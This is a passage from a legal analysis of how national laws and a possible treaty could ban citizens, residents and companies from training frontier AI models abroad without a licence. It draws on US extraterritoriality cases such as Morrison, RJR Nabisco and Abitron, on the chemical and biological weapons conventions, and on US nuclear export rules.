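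Opinion on whether states may treat permanent residents like nationals has shifted. The Harvard scholars rejected the idea because only a few states, including Denmark and Norway, did so. Ryngaert reports that some states have since begun to use residence as a basis for criminal jurisdiction and that others do not appear to have objected. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* goes further and describes nationality jurisdiction as covering "nationals and residents". A member state could therefore probably forbid a permanent resident to train models during a year abroad. Its claim would be much weaker if she had moved away for good, even if she still held a valid residence card. S. 321, the Senate bill that covers permanent residents "wherever located", does not make that distinction.

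A ban that applies only to a state's nationals does not cover stateless researchers. Italy's 1930 criminal code treated stateless people living in Italy as Italians, but in 1935 there was too little similar practice to support a general rule. Treaties have since filled some of the gap. The UN Convention against Corruption, for example, lets a party cover stateless people who habitually live on its territory, and a treaty on frontier training could copy that clause. The clause would affect few engineers, but without it a company could lawfully staff a foreign project with stateless ones.

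### Which companies are nationals?

The leading case on corporate nationality concerned a group built much like the AI company in the earlier example. Barcelona Traction, a holding company incorporated in Toronto in 1911 and headquartered there, produced electricity in Spain through subsidiaries (International Court of Justice, 1970). Belgium sued Spain over its treatment of the company because many of the shareholders were Belgian. The court rejected the claim. Under the traditional rule, the right to protect a company belongs to the state under whose law it was formed and where it has its registered office, which in this case was Canada, regardless of the shareholders' nationality.

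The judgment directly settles only which state may bring a claim on a company's behalf, but lawyers commonly use the same test to decide which state may regulate the company. Some legal systems instead use the company's seat, the place from which managers actually run the business. The tests usually give the same answer, but they differ for a company registered in a non-member state and managed from a member state. A member that uses incorporation would regard the company as foreign, while one that uses the seat could claim it as a national. The second member would have the stronger argument if the company's registered office abroad were only a mailing address.

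A company can change its nationality more easily than an engineer can. The Harvard draft gives a state jurisdiction over a company that had its nationality at the time of the offence. It does not cover companies that acquire that nationality later, as it does individuals. A developer could move its registration to a non-member state before the training run began. Its executives would still be citizens of the member state, which would also keep territorial jurisdiction over anything they did from offices there.

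Ryngaert identifies another, rarer basis, under which a state may act against artificial arrangements designed to evade its law. This would probably cover a developer that moved its registration a week before a training run but left its staff where they were, but not an established foreign company with no connection to the member state. Ownership is a less secure basis. The United States applies some sanctions to foreign companies because Americans control them, and other governments have protested.

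### When the host permits or sponsors the training

The host government has a stronger complaint when the project is its own policy. The principle of non-intervention forbids a state to coerce another over matters that each may decide for itself, including economic policy. Suppose the host pays for a national AI laboratory whose senior engineers are mostly citizens of member states. If every member orders its citizens to stop work, the project may collapse. The members would want that result, so the host could reasonably argue that they were using the engineers to overrule its decision.

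A ban confined to nationals probably does not breach the customary principle of non-intervention. A government that stops its citizens from working on a foreign project makes the project harder, but the host state remains free to pursue it with other people. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice declined to treat an American trade embargo and the end of American aid as breaches of the principle. It would be odd if a country could lawfully stop nearly all trade with Nicaragua but not stop its own engineers from working there. This reasoning would not cover threats of force against the data centre.

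States' jurisdictions also commonly overlap. The host has jurisdiction over the laboratory because the laboratory is on its territory, and the member state has jurisdiction over the engineer because she is its citizen. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog, customary law has no rule for deciding which claim comes first. In most cases the engineer can obey both governments, because the host allows her to train models but does not require it. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), when it found no true conflict between British and American law and applied American competition law to London reinsurers already regulated in Britain. Justice Scalia argued in dissent that the majority had given too little weight to Britain's interests.

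Sponsorship matters more when the host state compels the work or makes the engineer its official. An engineer compelled to do the work cannot obey both states' laws. An official might claim immunity for acts done on the host's behalf, and the Harvard draft requires states to respect whatever immunities international law grants. The director of a state laboratory would have a more plausible claim than a contractor who writes its training code, but it is doubtful how far either could use immunity against her own country.

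### Must a ban also be reasonable?

Scholars disagree most about whether a recognised link, such as nationality, is enough. In 1987 the Restatement (Third) treated reasonableness as a further limit under international law. Even with such a link, a state had to weigh its interests against those of other states and give way if regulation would be unreasonable. The idea came from American competition cases of the 1970s (Ryngaert and Vagias 2019, *Jurisdictional Reasonableness*). The current Restatement drops the requirement because its drafters found that states do not balance interests case by case as a matter of international law. US courts may still read a statute narrowly out of respect for other countries, but Dodge treats this as a rule of American law.

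Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, accepts most of that criticism. An earlier search for decisions supporting a customary duty to balance interests found only two, one from Germany's competition authority and one from the US Supreme Court. Ryngaert argues, however, that a duty to be reasonable may follow from more general principles, including non-intervention, proportionality and the ban on abusing rights. These principles do not depend on uniform state practice, so a shortage of cases would not rule out the duty. Dodge (2021) replies that the new Restatement did not abandon reasonableness, because the requirement of a genuine connection is itself the test of reasonableness and no further balancing is needed.

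The two views would give the same answer for an engineer who left a member state last month to join a banned project. They might differ for a woman who acquired a member state's citizenship at birth through a parent but has always lived in another country and works there under a licence from its government. On Dodge's view, her nationality is probably a sufficient connection. On Ryngaert's, a court could ask whether the member state's interest in her conduct justified overriding the host country's, and the answer might depend on how dangerous the training run was and how strict the host's own safety rules were.

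A legislature could avoid much of this dispute by exempting dual nationals who have lived in the host state for many years. But if many of the host's engineers were emigrants who had kept their first citizenship, the ban would no longer cover some of the people best able to build the model.

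## What must a statute say before courts apply it abroad?

Under the presumption against extraterritoriality, US courts apply a statute to training abroad only if Congress has clearly indicated that it applies there. International law would let Congress bind Americans everywhere, but the courts do not assume that Congress has used all of that authority. A single sentence in the statute can overcome the presumption. Without it, a ban on frontier training could be useless against a company that moves its training overseas.

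### The two-step test

The presumption against extraterritoriality exists partly because applying American law in other countries can provoke disputes with their governments, and partly because Congress usually has domestic problems in mind when it legislates. Courts apply the presumption even where no foreign law conflicts with the American one, so a prosecutor cannot overcome it by showing that the host state does not object.

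The current test grew out of a securities case, *Morrison v. National Australia Bank Ltd* (2010). Foreign investors alleged a fraud in Florida that affected share purchases in Australia. The US Supreme Court found no clear sign that the securities statute applied abroad. It then determined that the statute's focus was the purchase and sale of securities in the United States. The investors lost because they had bought their shares in Australia.

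In *RJR Nabisco, Inc. v. European Community* (2016), the court turned this reasoning into two steps:

1. Does the statute give a "clear, affirmative indication" that it applies abroad? If so, it applies as far as its terms allow.
2. If not, what is the statute's focus, and did the conduct relevant to that focus occur in the United States? If it occurred abroad, the statute does not apply, whatever else happened at home.

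The European Community and 26 of its member states sued the cigarette company RJR Nabisco under a racketeering statute, accusing it of laundering drug money. The statute does not expressly mention foreign conduct, but it builds on a list of other crimes, some of which plainly cover acts abroad, such as killing an American outside the United States. The court accepted this as a clear indication that the statute can apply abroad, but said such statutes are rare.

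*Abitron Austria GmbH v. Hetronic International, Inc.* (2023) made the second step stricter. Hetronic, an American maker of remote controls for construction equipment, had won about $96 million from foreign companies that used its trademarks, mostly in Europe. All nine justices agreed that the trademark statute did not apply abroad, but they split five to four on what makes a case domestic. Justice Sotomayor and three colleagues would have applied the statute wherever the foreign companies' conduct was likely to confuse American consumers. The majority required the infringing use itself to take place in the United States. A law meant to protect Americans from harm therefore may not cover foreign conduct that causes that harm.

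These two cases also show what wording is enough for courts to apply a statute abroad. The table compares phrases from the trademark statute and three criminal statutes that the court discussed in *RJR Nabisco*.

| Wording | Does it cover conduct abroad? |
|---|---|
| Use "in commerce", where "commerce" means all commerce that Congress may lawfully regulate | No |
| "There is extraterritorial jurisdiction over the conduct prohibited by this section" (assassination) | Yes, with no limit by nationality |
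| Offences outside the United States where "the defendant is a United States person" (money laundering) | Yes, for US persons |
| Conduct outside the United States if the offender or the hostage is a US national, among other links (hostage-taking) | Yes, if one of the links exists |

If Congress copied the assassination wording into a training ban, the ban as written would cover a Brazilian who trained a model in Brazil. According to *RJR Nabisco and the Runaway Canon*, a Virginia Law Review article, the Supreme Court has given judges little guidance on what to do once a statute applies abroad, so Congress would be wise to write limits on the ban's reach abroad itself.

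A statute should say whether its remedies, as well as its offences, apply abroad. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* (2026) on *RJR Nabisco* recounts that the justices agreed unanimously that the racketeering offences covered some conduct abroad, but split four to three on private lawsuits. The majority held that a private plaintiff could sue only over an injury in the United States. Courts could limit civil suits under a training ban in the same way if the ban mentioned foreign conduct only in its criminal section.

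### Testing a simple licensing clause

A clause saying "No person may train a covered model without a licence" would probably fail the first step, because "no person" is broad but doesn't indicate place. S. 5493, the Sanders bill, has the same weakness. A finding that unlicensed models endanger the whole world might not help, because courts ask whether Congress provided for foreign conduct, not whether it would have wanted to. An exemption for Americans who train abroad under an ally's licence would be better evidence that the ban applies abroad, since the exemption would otherwise have little purpose. But a prosecutor would still have to rely on inference, which one sentence expressly covering foreign training would avoid.

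At the second step, the government might argue that the clause focuses on protecting Americans from dangerous models. After *Abitron*, that argument would probably fail too. The offence is the act of training, so a court would ask where the training took place. The clause would cover a Portuguese engineer who trained a model on chips in Ohio, but not an American who trained one in Lisbon on Portuguese chips.

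It is harder to determine where training takes place when the work is done remotely. If engineers in San Francisco start and supervise a run on chips in a non-member state, "train" could refer to the computation, which happens abroad, or to the engineers' work, which happens in California. Congress could settle the point by defining "train" to include starting or controlling a run from the United States. It could also make directing or funding a foreign run from the United States a separate offence. Both rules would cover domestic conduct, so they would not have to overcome the presumption against extraterritoriality.

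### Americans abroad in the older cases

Prosecutors might rely on *United States v. Bowman* (1922) if a clause is badly drafted. Three Americans and a British merchant had allegedly planned to cheat a shipping corporation owned by the US government. They would order 1,000 tons of fuel oil for a ship in Rio de Janeiro, take only 600, and share the money for the missing 400. The fraud statute did not mention conduct abroad, but the Supreme Court held that it covered the Americans.

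Chief Justice Taft distinguished crimes against private people, such as murder and theft, from crimes that do not logically depend on where they happen. Congress must say so if it wants to punish crimes against private people abroad. Courts may infer that a law against the second kind of crime applies abroad from the nature of the offence, especially when the law protects the government from fraud or obstruction. A rule against bribing consuls, for example, would make little sense if it applied only at home.

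Part of this reasoning applies to unlicensed training, because an engineer can train a model as easily abroad as at home, and a ban confined to US territory would leave what Taft called "a large immunity". But the victim in *Bowman* was the government, whereas a training licence protects the public. In *United States v. Vilar* (2013), the federal appeals court in New York confined the exception to laws that protect the government's right to defend itself. A prosecutor could reply that an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten the government too, but that reading could also cover many ordinary safety laws.

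*Bowman* also comes from a period when the law was less consistent. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* post on *Bowman* describes decades in which the Supreme Court applied the presumption to some employment laws but allowed other statutes to cover foreign conduct. The recent cases treat the presumption as a general rule. They have not overruled *Bowman*, but relying on it to draft a new ban would be risky.

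*Blackmer v. United States* (1932) is better authority on what Congress may do than on how courts read unclear statutes, because the statute in that case expressly covered citizens abroad. Harry Blackmer, an American in France, ignored two subpoenas to come home and testify. A court fined him $30,000 for each and took the money from his property in the United States. The Supreme Court said that applying a law to citizens in foreign countries raises a question "of construction, not of legislative power". Blackmer still owed allegiance to the United States, so Congress could impose duties on him.

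*Skiriotes v. Florida* (1941) applied similar reasoning to a US state. Florida convicted a sponge diver, Lambiris Skiriotes, of using banned diving equipment about six nautical miles offshore. He argued that this was outside Florida's waters. The Supreme Court held that Florida could govern its own citizens on the high seas if it had a legitimate interest and did not conflict with federal law. It added that the United States may also govern its citizens in foreign countries if this does not infringe the rights of other nations or their people.

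The court held that Skiriotes could not invoke the rights of foreign governments in his own defence. If a host country had licensed a laboratory, an American engineer there would probably have to leave it to that country to object that a US ban infringed its rights. The case also suggests that California could restrict what its own citizens do in a floating data centre on the high seas. It is weaker support for a state law on training in another country, because no other country's territory was involved.

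### How France's general rule differs

Some countries do not need a clause covering conduct abroad in each statute, because their criminal codes contain a general rule for nationals. Article 113-6 of the French Penal Code applies French criminal law to any *crime*, the most serious class of offence, that a French national commits abroad. It covers a *délit*, the class below, only if the act is also an offence where it took place. The maximum penalty determines the class, and a *délit* carries at most ten years in prison.

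A French ban on unlicensed training would therefore cover a French engineer in a country that allowed such training if the maximum sentence were fifteen years, but not if it were five. France's ban on cloning a human being to produce a child applies to French scientists even in countries where cloning is lawful, because the crime carries up to thirty years in prison.

Parliament can also waive the requirement for a particular *délit*. It has done so for sexual offences against children, and that law covers people who habitually live in France as well as citizens. A waiver would be the better choice for frontier training if legislators thought fifteen years too harsh. France's general rule saves drafting, but lawmakers who overlook it may set a sentence without realising that it also determines how far the ban reaches abroad.

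### Which power would Congress use?

To apply abroad, a U.S. statute needs clear wording and, like every federal statute, must rest on a power that the Constitution gives Congress. The most obvious one here is the power to "regulate Commerce with foreign Nations". Courts have tested its limits mainly in cases about Americans who sexually abused children while living abroad. The PROTECT Act of 2003 makes this a crime for citizens and permanent residents even if no money changes hands. *Foreign Commerce Clause*, a summary of the Ninth Circuit's 2006 decision in *United States v. Clark*, quotes the court's conclusion that the act's explicit text "easily" overcame the presumption against applying U.S. statutes abroad.

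The federal appeals courts disagree about how to test whether Congress had the power to pass the law. In *United States v. Bollinger* (2015), the Fourth Circuit held that Congress may regulate activities that "demonstrably affect" foreign commerce, which is easier to show than the "substantial" effect required for commerce within the United States. In *United States of America v. Corrigan Clay* (2025), the Third Circuit applied the stricter domestic test and still upheld the law. Clay had abused his adopted daughter in Haiti, and no payment was involved. The judges reasoned that Congress was fighting a multibillion-dollar sex-tourism industry, and that requiring proof of payment would let many offenders escape.

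In *United States v. Micky Rife* (2022), the Sixth Circuit took a much narrower view of Congress's power over foreign commerce. Rife, a teacher from Kentucky, had abused two pupils in Cambodia years after moving there. The court concluded that "commerce" meant trade and transport when the Constitution was adopted, and that the abuse was neither. The judges wrote that if travelling abroad were enough, Congress could regulate everything an American did afterwards, including "consuming foie gras".

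Most frontier training would be easier to connect with commerce than these crimes are. A company that spends $100 million on a foreign run buys or rents chips, pays staff across borders and usually plans to sell access to the model. That should satisfy the Third and Fourth Circuits. The Sixth Circuit might be less receptive, because it noted that the founding generation distinguished commerce from manufacturing. A defence lawyer could argue that training a model is closer to making a product than to trading one. The prosecution would then do better to charge the cross-border payments.

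The hardest case would be an American who trains a model for a host government, on local chips and with no plan to sell it. Prosecutors in most circuits could rely on *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), in which the Supreme Court let Congress ban home-grown marijuana because exempting it would undermine control of the wider drug market. Exempting non-commercial laboratories could undermine a licensing system in the same way. The Sixth Circuit, however, declined to extend *Raich*'s reasoning to foreign commerce.

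*Blackmer* suggests more broadly that Congress can regulate citizens abroad simply because they are citizens. The government made this argument in *Clay*, but only at oral argument, and the Third Circuit declined to decide it. The duty in *Blackmer* was to testify, which is unusually central to how government functions, so it is uncertain whether the same power would support a ban on Americans training AI models abroad without a license.

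### What a treaty would add

A treaty would give Congress a second source of power that does not depend on whether training counts as commerce. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld a law protecting migratory birds because it carried out a treaty with Britain, which acted for Canada. Lower courts had struck down a similar law that Congress passed before the treaty existed.

Rife lost his appeal for the same reason. The United States had ratified a UN protocol on the sexual exploitation of children, which requires its parties to criminalise child prostitution and the production of child pornography by their nationals anywhere in the world. The Sixth Circuit held that Congress could punish Rife under its power to carry out treaties. The D.C. Circuit (2019) had already accepted that argument in *United States v. Park*, which concerned an American in Vietnam. That court asked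 only whether the American law was "rationally related" to carrying out the protocol, which is an easy test to pass.

A frontier-training treaty with an express duty to bind nationals would therefore give Congress strong grounds to ban Americans from such work abroad, even unpaid work in a government laboratory. MIRI's draft would help less, because it does not clearly contain that duty. The government could still argue that a ban on Americans abroad serves the draft's purpose of preventing superintelligence. An accord signed by the president alone might not give Congress any new power, because *Missouri v. Holland* concerned a treaty that two-thirds of the Senate had approved.

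The treaty power is less secure than the number of convictions suggests. The judges in *Rife* followed *Missouri v. Holland* because it bound them, but warned that a treaty on climate change or infectious disease might let Congress regulate almost anything. The Supreme Court avoided the same question in *Bond v. United States* (2014). The Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Foreign Commerce Clause Power Questioned* (2022) reads *Rife* as inviting the Supreme Court to reconsider the question. Congress should therefore rely on both the treaty power and the foreign commerce power, and record how foreign training affects trade in chips, computing and AI services. A ban on commercial training would then have a good chance of surviving even if the Supreme Court narrowed *Missouri v. Holland*.

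A treaty would not by itself overcome the presumption against extraterritoriality. Judges might consider the treaty as context, but the implementing law would still need clear wording that it applies abroad.

### Objections from individual engineers

An engineer who has lived abroad for years might argue that punishing her for work with no connection to the United States is arbitrary and so denies her due process. *Blackmer* is a strong answer if she is a citizen, since the court held that moving to France had not ended Blackmer's obligations to the United States. The Ninth Circuit also treated citizenship as a sufficient connection in *Clark*. A permanent resident who has left for good has a better argument, as in international law. Congress could avoid that dispute by covering permanent residents only while their main home is in the United States.

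She might also say that she did not know about the law. Under *Blackmer*, a citizen must take notice of the laws that apply to her abroad. The Supreme Court made a narrow exception in *Lambert v. California* (1957), when it overturned the conviction of a woman who had failed to register with the Los Angeles police as a former offender, because nothing had alerted her to the duty. Starting a training run that costs millions of dollars is a much more deliberate act than living in a city without registering.

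Honest mistakes about the facts are a more serious risk. An engineer who works on one component may not know how much computation the whole run will use, or that the company's licence has expired. The law should punish only people who know these facts. It should also fix a method for counting FLOP, because a threshold gives fair warning only if engineers can tell when a run will cross it. The Constitution forbids punishing acts that were lawful when committed, so a ban would need a starting date and probably a short period for closing down runs already under way.

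Blackmer lost partly because he had received personal notice and a chance to be heard. The court allowed the hearing to proceed without him only because it did not treat contempt as an ordinary criminal prosecution. An engineer facing prison would have stronger rights, including the right to attend her trial, so a prosecutor would normally have to wait until she came home or another country handed her over.

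Free speech is the strongest objection to a ban on supplying know-how. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A training run that uses thousands of chips for three months is conduct rather than speech, and the government can regulate conduct for reasons unrelated to ideas. But an engineer who sends code or explains a training method is communicating, even if she also helps someone complete a banned run.

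The government's best precedent is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving designated terrorist groups training and expert advice, even when the advice concerned peaceful activities. The court stressed that Americans could still speak and write independently about the groups. An AI law would be easier to defend if it similarly covered help that someone knowingly provides to a particular unlicensed training run, but not publication or general teaching. But a judge might be more sceptical than in *Holder*, because a commercial laboratory in a friendly country is not a terrorist group. The government would need good evidence that unlicensed training is dangerous and that a narrower rule would not work.

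### A model clause

The following clause would make clear that the ban applies abroad, without extending it to every foreigner. The rest of the act would define "covered model" and specify which licences count.

> (a) No United States person, wherever located, may knowingly train a covered model anywhere in the world without a recognised licence, or knowingly direct, fund or provide services for such training by anyone else. (b) This section, and every criminal penalty and civil remedy for violating it, applies to conduct outside the United States, whether or not local law permits that conduct. (c) "United States person" means a US citizen or permanent resident, an entity organised under US federal or state law, or an entity that any such person or entity controls. "Services" does not include publishing research or general teaching.

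In part (a), "wherever located" applies to companies as well as individuals, which avoids the gap in S. 321. The word "knowingly" protects an engineer who does not know that the run is above the threshold or lacks a licence. It does not excuse someone who knows these facts but has never read the statute. A "recognised" licence could come from another member state or an international consortium, so an American could work lawfully on an approved project in Geneva. The ban on directing, funding and providing services applies even if the people doing the training are foreigners who have committed no offence under US law. Without this ban, those foreigners could carry out the run with American money and advice.

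Part (b) supplies the clear indication of foreign reach that the Supreme Court requires. It covers remedies separately because the Court in *RJR Nabisco* considered the foreign reach of a statute's remedies apart from that of its prohibitions. The government could therefore seek a court order to stop a foreign training run as well as prosecute afterwards. The words about local law prevent an engineer from using the host state's permission as a defence, and they don't protect her if the host orders her to do the work. Congress might add a defence for that situation, but it would have to exclude orders that a friendly host issued on request.

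The definition in part (c) limits the ban to people and companies with a lasting link to the United States. The reference to controlled entities is the part most likely to cause a diplomatic dispute. Congress could remove it and keep the rest, but the subsidiary in the earlier example could then run the training itself, provided no US person knowingly directed, funded or helped it. The exclusion for publishing and teaching answers the strongest free-speech objection, but it leaves a gap, because a published method can help an unlicensed laboratory as much as private advice can.

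## How do weapons-treaty laws reach nationals abroad?

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member state to make it a crime for its citizens to work on chemical weapons anywhere in the world. A treaty on frontier training could use almost the same clause. But the convention bans chemical weapons outright, whereas a treaty on training would probably allow it under licence. US nuclear law is a closer model, because it forbids Americans to help produce plutonium or enriched uranium abroad without government authorisation.

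### The nationality clause in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees, has 193 parties and bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. *Article VII* requires each party to prohibit people and companies on its territory, or in other places under its jurisdiction, from doing anything the convention forbids states to do. Each party must back this ban with criminal penalties and extend them to banned activity "undertaken anywhere by natural persons, possessing its nationality".

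The duty to regulate conduct at home covers both human beings ("natural persons") and companies ("legal persons"), but the duty to regulate conduct abroad covers only human beings. If a Dutch firm made nerve agent in a country outside the convention, the convention would require the Netherlands to have a law for prosecuting the firm's Dutch chemists and directors, but not one for prosecuting the firm itself.

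This omission would matter more for AI than for chemical weapons. A handful of chemists can make a dangerous quantity of nerve agent, but a frontier training run needs a budget that usually only a company or government can supply. Negotiators who borrow the clause should extend it to companies.

In another respect, the clause suits a training treaty well because it makes no exception for countries where the work is lawful. A party whose criminal code normally requires double criminality would therefore have to waive that condition. Article VII also obliges parties to give each other legal assistance, which would help a prosecutor whose evidence was in another member state, but a host country outside the treaty would owe no such help.

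### The American and British versions

Congress carried out the clause in 1998 through section 229 of the federal criminal code. The U.S. Code's *Chemical Weapons* chapter makes it unlawful for "any person" to make, possess or use a chemical weapon, or to help others do so. A separate paragraph gives the United States jurisdiction when a US national commits the offence abroad, giving courts the clear indication of foreign reach they look for. The law also covers foreigners who attack Americans abroad or US government property anywhere.

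The US Code gives "national" its immigration-law meaning, which covers citizens and a small group of other people who owe permanent allegiance to the United States, mostly from American Samoa. A permanent resident who made nerve agent in another country would therefore fall outside the nationality rule. It is unclear whether the rule covers companies, because the chapter's definition of "person" includes corporations but Congress borrowed a definition of "national" designed for individuals. A US corporation could escape liability for a plant abroad by arguing that it is a person but not a national. S. 321, the Senate bill on AI work with China, avoids this problem by listing organisations in its definition of a US person.

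An offender can go to prison for any number of years, and if someone dies, the sentence is life imprisonment or death. Some of the lesser remedies would suit AI better. The attorney general can sue for up to $100,000 per violation, under the lower standard of proof used in civil cases, and can seek an injunction against the offence or preparations for it. After a hearing, the president can suspend a violator's right to export from the United States without waiting for a conviction, even if the violator is an American living abroad. A similar power in a training ban could stop a company from shipping American chips to its foreign data centre even if its managers were out of reach.

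Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 goes further than the convention requires by expressly covering companies. Section 3 applies the main offence to acts abroad by British nationals, Scottish partnerships and bodies incorporated in the United Kingdom. The government can extend the offence to companies formed in the Channel Islands, the Isle of Man or a colony, and it extended the section to Jersey in 1998. A British training ban would need a similar power, because a developer could easily set up a company in Jersey.

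Neither country's law would automatically cover the foreign subsidiary in the training example. A subsidiary that a London company forms in Singapore is not incorporated in the United Kingdom. The subsidiary's British directors would still be liable for their own part in the offence, and the parent might be liable for helping it.

### The looser duty on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has no clause on nationals. Article IV (reproduced by the University of Oregon) requires each party to prohibit and prevent the banned activities within its territory, "under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere". "Jurisdiction" is as ambiguous here as in MIRI's draft agreement on superintelligence, so a government could argue that it excludes citizens overseas.

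The parties have tried to fill this gap at their review conferences. According to a United Nations guide to the convention, the conferences in 2006, 2011 and 2016 called on states to cover acts anywhere by natural or legal persons of their nationality. This request is broader than the duty in the Chemical Weapons Convention because it includes companies. But it is also much weaker, because it applies only "if constitutionally possible" and a call from a review conference does not amend the treaty.

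The United States had already gone beyond Article IV. In 1990, Congress created section 175 of the criminal code, which applies abroad to offences "committed by or against a national of the United States". Under the U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2013), the offence includes knowingly helping a foreign state to develop such a weapon, so an American scientist could not defend herself by showing that the host government had hired her. A training ban would also need to prohibit helping foreign states if it is to cover an engineer in another country's national laboratory.

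Britain's *Biological Weapons Act 1974* had no clause on British people and companies abroad until it was amended in 2001, after the September 11 attacks. The amending act's part on *Weapons of Mass Destruction* also created a nuclear weapons offence that applies to them abroad and carries a life sentence.

| Law | Individuals covered for acts abroad | Companies covered for acts abroad |
|---|---|---|
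| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VII | Each party must cover its nationals | No duty |
| US section 229 (chemical) | US nationals, and foreigners who attack Americans or US property | Unclear |
| UK Chemical Weapons Act 1996 | British nationals | Those formed in the UK, with power to add some offshore companies |
| Biological Weapons Convention, Article IV | No express duty | No express duty |
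| US section 175 (biological) | US nationals, and foreigners whose victims are Americans | Unclear |
| UK Biological Weapons Act 1974, as amended | British nationals | Those formed in the UK, with power to add some offshore companies |

Britain passed its chemical weapons law in 1996, a year before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, and the United States passed its own in 1998. Their rules on biological weapons work abroad came 26 and 15 years, respectively, after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. Other things had changed by the 1990s, including the fear of terrorism, so the treaty wording may not explain the whole difference. The difference is still a reason to put an express duty in a training treaty rather than hope that governments will infer one.

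### How many states have adopted the rule, and do they use it?

By the end of July 2025, 132 of the 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had reported adopting the nationality rule in full and nine had reported adopting it in part, according to OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). In 2013, 122 parties had reported adopting it in full. More than a quarter of the parties had not reported even a partial rule 28 years after the convention took effect, although the OPCW counts the rule among the minimum measures every party needs.

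These figures come from the governments themselves. When a government does not answer the annual questionnaire, the OPCW generally carries over its earlier status, and 57 parties did not answer in 2025. About half of the parties without the rule have reported no implementing law. The other 25 or so have passed some legislation but have not reported extending it to their nationals abroad.

A training treaty could still work with a gap of this size if the missing states had few AI engineers. It would do much worse if even one or two of the states where most AI engineers hold citizenship were missing. The treaty could require each government to pass the rule on nationals before its companies could share in the benefits of a joint project.

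Statutes are easier to count than prosecutions. The Verification Research, Training and Information Centre (VERTIC), a charity that helps governments carry out weapons treaties, has begun to collect cases from around the world (*About the database*). The best-known conviction of a national for supplying a foreign chemical weapons programme was under the law of war crimes, for conduct that took place before most of these laws existed.

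Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, sold Iraq large quantities of a chemical that Saddam Hussein's government used to make mustard gas in the 1980s. Italian police arrested him in 1989 at the request of the United States, but he was soon free and fled to Iraq, where he stayed until the American invasion of 2003. He then returned to the Netherlands. A Dutch court convicted him in 2005 of complicity in war crimes and sentenced him to 15 years in prison, which an appeal court raised to 17.

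Van Anraat's nationality gave his own country a basis for trying him long after the sales. But Iraq protected him for 14 years, and the trial came too late to stop the weapons. A similar prosecution might deter other engineers, but a training run can finish in months, so prosecution could not be the main way to interrupt one in a country that shelters the people involved.

### What *Bond* decided about implementing laws

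The most important American case on the chemical weapons law concerned domestic conduct. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had fathered a child with her close friend Myrlinda Haynes. Bond took an arsenic-based chemical from her employer, bought another chemical online, and spread them on Haynes's car door, mailbox and doorknob at least 24 times. Haynes's only injury was a minor thumb burn. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under section 229, and she received six years in prison.

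In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed to overturn Bond's conviction. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six of them, accepted that the definition of a chemical weapon could literally include what Bond had used. But states normally prosecute local assaults, and he would not assume that Congress meant to take over that work without a clear indication in the statute. He found none in section 229. The other three justices thought the statute plainly covered Bond and was unconstitutional as applied to her.

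The majority therefore narrowed section 229 without striking it down. It did not decide how far Congress can rely on a treaty for power it would otherwise lack, or cast doubt on the paragraph about US nationals abroad, since Bond had acted entirely in Pennsylvania.

Most prosecutions under a training ban would look very different from Bond's. Local police do not usually handle offences like a training run that costs millions of dollars, and applying the ban in another country would not displace a US state's criminal law. The risk of a similar ruling is greater when the defendant has little to do with the training. If Congress banned all "assistance" to an unlicensed run, a prosecutor might charge an Ohio electrician who repaired the lights in a data centre, and a court might doubt that Congress had meant to go so far. A narrower list of banned services, tied to the training itself, would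 make that doubt less likely.

### The US licence for nuclear work abroad

Section 57b of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 forbids any person to engage "directly or indirectly" in developing or producing special nuclear material outside the United States without authorisation. A law on AI training abroad would likewise require permission before a person takes part in a foreign project. Special nuclear material means plutonium and certain forms of uranium, including enriched uranium. Because an ordinary reactor creates plutonium in its fuel as it runs, the ban covers civilian power stations as well as weapons plants.

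The words "outside the United States" describe where the production happens, not where the person is, so an engineer who advises a foreign reactor project from Tennessee needs permission just as much as one who moves to the site. The Department of Energy's regulations, 10 CFR Part 810, apply the rule to everyone subject to US jurisdiction and explain which activities it covers. These activities include designing reactors, making fuel and transferring the relevant technology, which can mean sharing drawings or giving advice.

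#### General and specific authorisations

Part 810 offers two kinds of permission. A general authorisation lets people do less sensitive work in countries on an approved list, such as Canada, France and Japan, without applying first. They must report the work to the department soon after starting. All other work needs a specific authorisation. This includes helping with the most sensitive processes, such as enriching uranium and separating plutonium from used fuel, even in an approved country.

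The secretary of energy may grant a specific authorisation only after finding that the work will not be "inimical to the interest of the United States". The State Department must agree, and the secretary must consult the departments of commerce and defence and the nuclear regulator. Under the regulations, officials must consider whether the host country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, accepts international inspections and could get comparable help elsewhere. The US government usually also seeks a promise from the host government that it will not use the technology for weapons or pass it on without consent.

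A training law could copy much of this system. Americans could work on licensed runs in member states under a general authorisation if they reported the project. Work on runs in non-member states would need specific approval, which the government could refuse if the laboratory did not allow inspections.

It would also be wise to copy a change the Department of Energy made in 2015. Its regulations used to list the countries that needed specific authorisation. They now list the countries that do not, so an unlisted country falls under the stricter rule by default. With a similar list, a developer could not exploit the months between a country becoming an AI haven and the government responding.

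Requiring specific authorisations causes delay. Nuclear companies have long complained that getting one can take more than a year, partly because foreign governments are slow to give their promises. AI developers would object even more strongly, since a model can become outdated in that time. A legal deadline for decisions would help, but officials who ran short of time might approve or refuse applications without studying them properly.

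#### Subsidiaries, publications and penalties

Part 810 also covers technology that a US company transfers through subsidiaries, contractors or licensees under its direction or control. An American reactor company therefore can't avoid the rule by sending its designs through a French subsidiary. This makes the parent responsible for work it controls without declaring the subsidiary American, which S. 321 would do. The rule's reach is less clear when a subsidiary uses its own technology and staff and makes its own decisions.

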